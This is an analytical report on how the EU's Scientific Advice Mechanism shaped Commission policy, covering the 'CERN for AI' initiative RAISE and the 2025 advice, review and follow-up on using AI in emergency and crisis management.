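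The harshest criticism concerns the comparison with CERN. The opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words*, in Science Business, dismisses the Commission's work on AI in science as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe calls. This is a mostly fair description of the pilot. CERN gives scientists a machine they could not otherwise use, while the pilot mainly gives them grants and easier access to machines the EU was going to build anyway.

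### How much of this came from the advisors?

The Scientific Advice Mechanism states that von der Leyen's guidelines "directly" took up its recommendation for a facility for "academic research into AI". That describes the recommendation loosely, since EDIRAS was mainly for research that uses AI. The timing and the similar names of the two councils are consistent with the claim. Grobert, then the group's chair, clearly saw a connection. European Interest reported that she welcomed "this proposal gaining traction" on the day von der Leyen made her promise.

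However, von der Leyen did not mention the advisors when she made the promise. She attributed her priorities to her own consultations, discussions with parties in the European Parliament, and the agenda national leaders had agreed. The four reports she recommended to all Commissioners in her letter to Virkkunen included Mario Draghi's on European competitiveness, but not the advisors' opinion.

The idea also predates the opinion. In February 2020 the Commission was considering a "lighthouse centre" for AI with a role like CERN's, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). Researchers already disagreed about whether to concentrate the work in one place. Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects* uses the CERN for AI as a case study of how scientists campaign for such projects. At a summit in Paris in February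 2025, von der Leyen claimed to have "launched" the idea.

Draghi's influence probably came later. His report appeared in September 2024, after von der Leyen had made her promise, although she had said she would draw on it. Reddel and Pataki quoted his warning that Europe might become "totally dependent" on foreign AI models in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. They wanted a far more ambitious project and complained that earlier proposals "focused narrowly" on science and academia. Near the start of its strategy, the Commission cites Draghi's report as a reason to use AI to close Europe's innovation gap. But RAISE is an initiative for science, which is closer to the advisors' proposal than to the project Reddel and Pataki wanted.

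The best evidence for the advisors' influence is in that strategy. The Commission says in a footnote that the advice "informed" the strategy, and cites SAPEA's evidence review on how AI is changing research. But the footnote is attached to a sentence about the strategy's general aims, not the design of RAISE. The Commission credits other work for some measures that resemble the advice. It attributes its monitoring plans to the Heitor report, a 2024 review of EU research and innovation policy, and supports its case for flexible funding with an exercise in which national governments compared their policies.

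When the strategy came out, the Scientific Advice Mechanism (2025) claimed more cautiously on social media that many of the Commission's actions "reflect" its advice, and gave RAISE and the planned observatory as examples. This is easier to defend than the claim that the Commission took up the recommendation directly. By 2024 a CERN for AI already had political support but no settled purpose, and the advisors offered a version designed for scientists in every field. The research department, which houses their secretariat, knew that version well. The choice of a network is weaker evidence of their influence, because a network is also cheaper to start than a single centre and avoids an argument over which country should host one.

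## What did the advisors say about AI in crisis management?

In December 2025 the advisors recommended that the EU assess the risks of AI tools for crisis management, and compare the tools with other options, before using them widely. Their short statement accompanied a review in which SAPEA found AI useful for tasks such as flood warning and damage mapping. The Commission has since begun to train civil protection staff in AI and to look for tools it could use more widely, but there is no public sign of the risk assessment.

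### A faster kind of advice

The request came from the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which monitors emergencies and supports the response at European level. The centre is part of DG ECHO, the Commission department for civil protection and humanitarian aid, which had also requested the group's 2022 advice on strategic crisis management. That advice prompted the new request. The centre asked about the benefits and risks of using AI to prepare for and respond to crises, and how to reduce the risks. This question was more open than the one behind the 2024 opinion, which was about speeding up the use of AI in science, so the advisors had more room for caution.

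SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) is a rapid evidence review that took less than six months. The evidence review for a full opinion usually takes SAPEA 9 to 12 months. Eight experts, led by Tina Comes of the German Aerospace Center and TU Delft, drafted the rapid review, and a wider group checked it. SAPEA had held four workshops for the 2024 opinion. For the rapid review, it planned a three-hour online workshop in October, according to Academia Europaea's call for nominations, *European Commission’s Scientific Advice Mechanism* (2025).

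Because the deadline was short, the experts searched the literature selectively and borrowed some findings from other fields, such as health. They did not rate individual products, because any list would soon be out of date. Instead, they offered criteria for choosing a tool, which a crisis centre can use to decide what to ask a supplier.

The advisors' own text, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025), is much shorter, at six pages, and all seven current advisors signed it.

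### Frequent hazards and rare ones

SAPEA found that AI performs best on well-defined tasks with plenty of data. It can monitor sensors and satellite images continuously for signs of a flood or wildfire, map damaged buildings soon afterwards, and sort through social media posts faster than human analysts. AI is well suited to floods, wildfires and droughts because they happen often and in similar ways, so it has many past cases to learn from.

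AI does worse when past cases are rare or differ from the current one. A system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another because the hydrology, sensors or historical records differ. UCP Knowledge Network's *Do you know how AI can be used in crisis management*, a summary for civil protection staff, points out that this matters if wildfires start to occur further north than before.

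SAPEA defines an emergency as a serious situation of a kind that recurs regularly enough for professionals to prepare for it, and a crisis as a severe threat to a society or system that people must respond to under deep uncertainty. It then uses the two words flexibly, which obscures the fact that its evidence supports the use of AI much more in emergencies, as it defines them, than in crises.

Responders may have plenty of data and still lack the information they need. For example, satellite images can show how far a flood has spread, but not how many people it has trapped without safe drinking water.

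### Weather forecasting

SAPEA's four case studies cover weather forecasting, disinformation, disaster response in Nepal and the COVID-19 pandemic. Weather forecasting offers some of the best evidence for AI, because forecasters can check every prediction against what happened.

Conventional weather forecasts come from numerical models, which use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI models learn statistical patterns from past weather, including some that physical theory does not capture. SAPEA reports that AI models have outperformed the best numerical models "by up to 10 days" in forecasting global weather, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means forecasts for up to ten days ahead, not ten extra days of warning.

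AI models' reliance on past weather is also a weakness, because climate change alters the patterns they have learned and the most dangerous events may have few or no precedents. The models also tend to be overconfident, especially when conditions differ from their training data, so a forecaster may get no hint that a prediction is unreliable. SAPEA does see early signs of progress, particularly with rare tropical cyclones.

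SAPEA suggests three ways to reduce the problem:

- **Build in physical knowledge.** Developers can give a model known relationships of cause and effect, so that it depends less on past patterns.
- **Combine models.** Numerical models are often better at extrapolating to events unlike any in the records, while AI models may be more accurate in familiar conditions. Disagreement between them also gives forecasters a better idea of the uncertainty.
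- **Calibrate confidence.** If a model gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. Users can then tell when to trust it.

These are reasons to add AI to existing forecasting systems rather than replace them. The EU's Destination Earth programme already builds detailed simulations of the planet. According to the European Commission (2025), one of them simulates extreme weather a few days ahead at a resolution of 4.4 km worldwide and 500 to 750 metres over Europe. This detail could help a city prepare for a flood, although a fine resolution does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

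### Vulnerability and hard choices

AI is harder to evaluate when there is nothing to check its answers against. SAPEA cites Savelberg and colleagues (2025), who compared two ways of ranking communes in Burkina Faso by how vulnerable their people were. One was INFORM, an index whose designers choose and combine indicators based on theory. The other used principal component analysis, a statistical method that automatically finds the main patterns in a dataset. Both used the same data, yet many of the communes that one method ranked among the most vulnerable were among the least vulnerable in the other ranking.

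An aid agency would send help to different places depending on which ranking it used, and it has no direct measure of vulnerability to check the rankings against. Principal component analysis is more than a century old and far simpler than current AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a newer system would perform, although a more powerful model would not provide a direct measure of vulnerability either.

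SAPEA is most cautious about using AI in decisions. It warns that large language models can invent plausible but false information, and that people who rely on them may lose skills and stop thinking critically. It acknowledges that there is little research on these models in crises, so most of its evidence comes from general studies. The models have improved a great deal since those studies, so the warnings about errors may already be dated.

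SAPEA advises against referring any morally difficult choice to AI, and its moral objection applies however capable the models are. Crises can force governments to choose between competing interests and rights, as they did during the pandemic. SAPEA argues that AI cannot take part in the democratic debate that should settle such conflicts, and doubts that AI has any mandate to make the decisions.

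For other decisions, SAPEA distinguishes three levels of human control. A person can approve each action, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or let it run alone. Approval is a weak safeguard if the person cannot understand or question the system's recommendations. SAPEA found no evidence yet on how much control different crisis tasks require. This is a serious gap because both the advisors and the Commission rely on human control as a safeguard.

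The AI Act covers only some uses of AI in crisis management. It treats systems that rank emergency calls or dispatch ambulances and fire crews as high-risk, and requires human oversight of them. SAPEA understands the Act as not normally classing general tools for early warning or situational awareness as high-risk. It still lists satellite damage mapping among the tools that do not yet fully meet the high-risk requirements, although many such tools may never have to.

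### What the advisors added

PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* lists six recommendations:

- a formal technical assessment of the risks of AI tools for crisis management;
- an inventory of the tools that environmental, health and other agencies in member states may already be using;
- systematic attention to opportunity cost, meaning what else the money and effort spent on AI could achieve;
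- use of the group's 2022 recommendations on strategic crisis management;
- people at the centre of decisions;
- training for staff in both AI and non-AI tools.

The risk assessment is the most important of these. According to Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, the advisors wanted it to cover cybersecurity, the resilience of AI systems and the EU's strategic autonomy, and to compare the added value of AI for each use with that of other options. Nobody has yet assessed these risks for the EU's crisis management system as a whole. Tools that seem safe individually could still fail together if they depend on the same network or foreign supplier. Comes similarly warned in UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management* that technology from outside Europe "could suddenly become unavailable".

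The advisors were more cautious than SAPEA, mainly because they wanted agencies to establish that AI was the better choice before adopting it. A flood agency might find, for instance, that more river gauges would save more lives than new software. SAPEA's policy options include AI training, benchmarks, data standards and European technology, most of which would help agencies use AI well. SAPEA had already identified tasks that AI should not do, but the advisors wanted a comparison even for tasks that AI can do. An editorial note to the interview with Comes describes the advisors' recommendations as conditions that should be in place "ahead of any widespread use".

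The inventory also goes beyond the review. SAPEA had good reason not to list every product on the market, but the advisors wanted to know which tools public agencies were already using. That list would also need updating, but without it the EU could not carry out a convincing risk assessment because it would not know which systems to assess.

SAPEA proposed a European Data Preparedness Framework, with common standards and data-sharing agreements that countries would approve before a crisis. In ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*, Comes explained that AI "cannot easily bridge" a fragmented data landscape. The advisors did not mention the framework in their six recommendations, although much of what SAPEA hopes AI will do across borders depends on it.

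### What the Commission did next

In the same month, the European Commission set out its own plans, which would use existing funding, in a paper for an international meeting on AI and natural hazards. It estimated that Horizon Europe had already put more than €300 million into AI for managing disasters. It also recommended SAPEA's policy options to the civil protection community.

DG ECHO then put AI on the agenda for a meeting of Europe's civil protection directors-general in Nicosia on 15 and 16 April 2026. It sent them a background note, the European Commission's *AI for emergency and crisis management* (2026), which Estonia's Rescue Board entered in its public register. The note explains what AI can and cannot do, summarises SAPEA's review and gives five of the review's policy options as examples. The advisors' statement is attached as an annex, but the main text does not set out any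 of their recommendations, including the one for a risk assessment before AI is widely used.

The Commission has come closest to meeting the advisors' recommendation on training. The first module of an online course on AI for disaster management, aimed at policymakers and operational staff, opened in March 2026, and DG ECHO planned four more that year. The advisors also wanted staff to practise with non-AI tools, which the course does not cover. The Commission does acknowledge the need for contingency plans in case a power cut, lost connection or cyberattack makes AI unusable.

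The Commission also agrees that people should make the decisions. Its December paper states that AI systems "should never replace human decision making" and that every operational tool should keep a human in the loop. The paper does not explain how to ensure that a tired official in an emergency really examines the system's advice.

The Commission has done less about the inventory. DG ECHO is commissioning a study of what countries need in order to expand their use of AI, and which EU-funded tools could meet those needs. The study will identify tools to promote, whereas the advisors wanted a list of tools already in use. DG ECHO also asked the directors-general for examples of AI applications they were using or deploying, and their answers could be a start on that list.

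The note and the December paper contain no plan for the comparative risk assessment. The Commission intends to test selected AI tools in real operations. These trials should reveal some of the tools' faults, but they could show that a tool works without showing that it works better than the alternatives. DG ECHO did ask the directors-general how to manage risk and where restraint might be necessary.

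The Commission is preparing to use more AI. It wants to increase funding for innovation procurement, in which public bodies help to develop and buy new products. It also plans a platform that will use AI to help allocate resources during wildfires from early 2027 and floods from late 2027. If the platform sets priorities for sending out emergency crews, it could count as high-risk under the AI Act. The advisors' comparison would be most useful for this kind of system.

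Neither document mentions the 2022 recommendations or proposes a way to weigh opportunity costs. Those costs exist even though the Commission planned no additional funding, because money from existing programmes could pay for other kinds of preparation.

The advice probably had little influence on some of the Commission's plans. DG ECHO had been running workshops on AI for two years. At one of them, Deputy Director-General Hans Das cited climate hazards, security threats and tight budgets as reasons to innovate, according to the UCP Knowledge Network's report *AI for preparedness* (September 2025). The Commission used almost the same words in its December paper, which suggests that it based at least part of the paper on work that began before the advisors published their statement.
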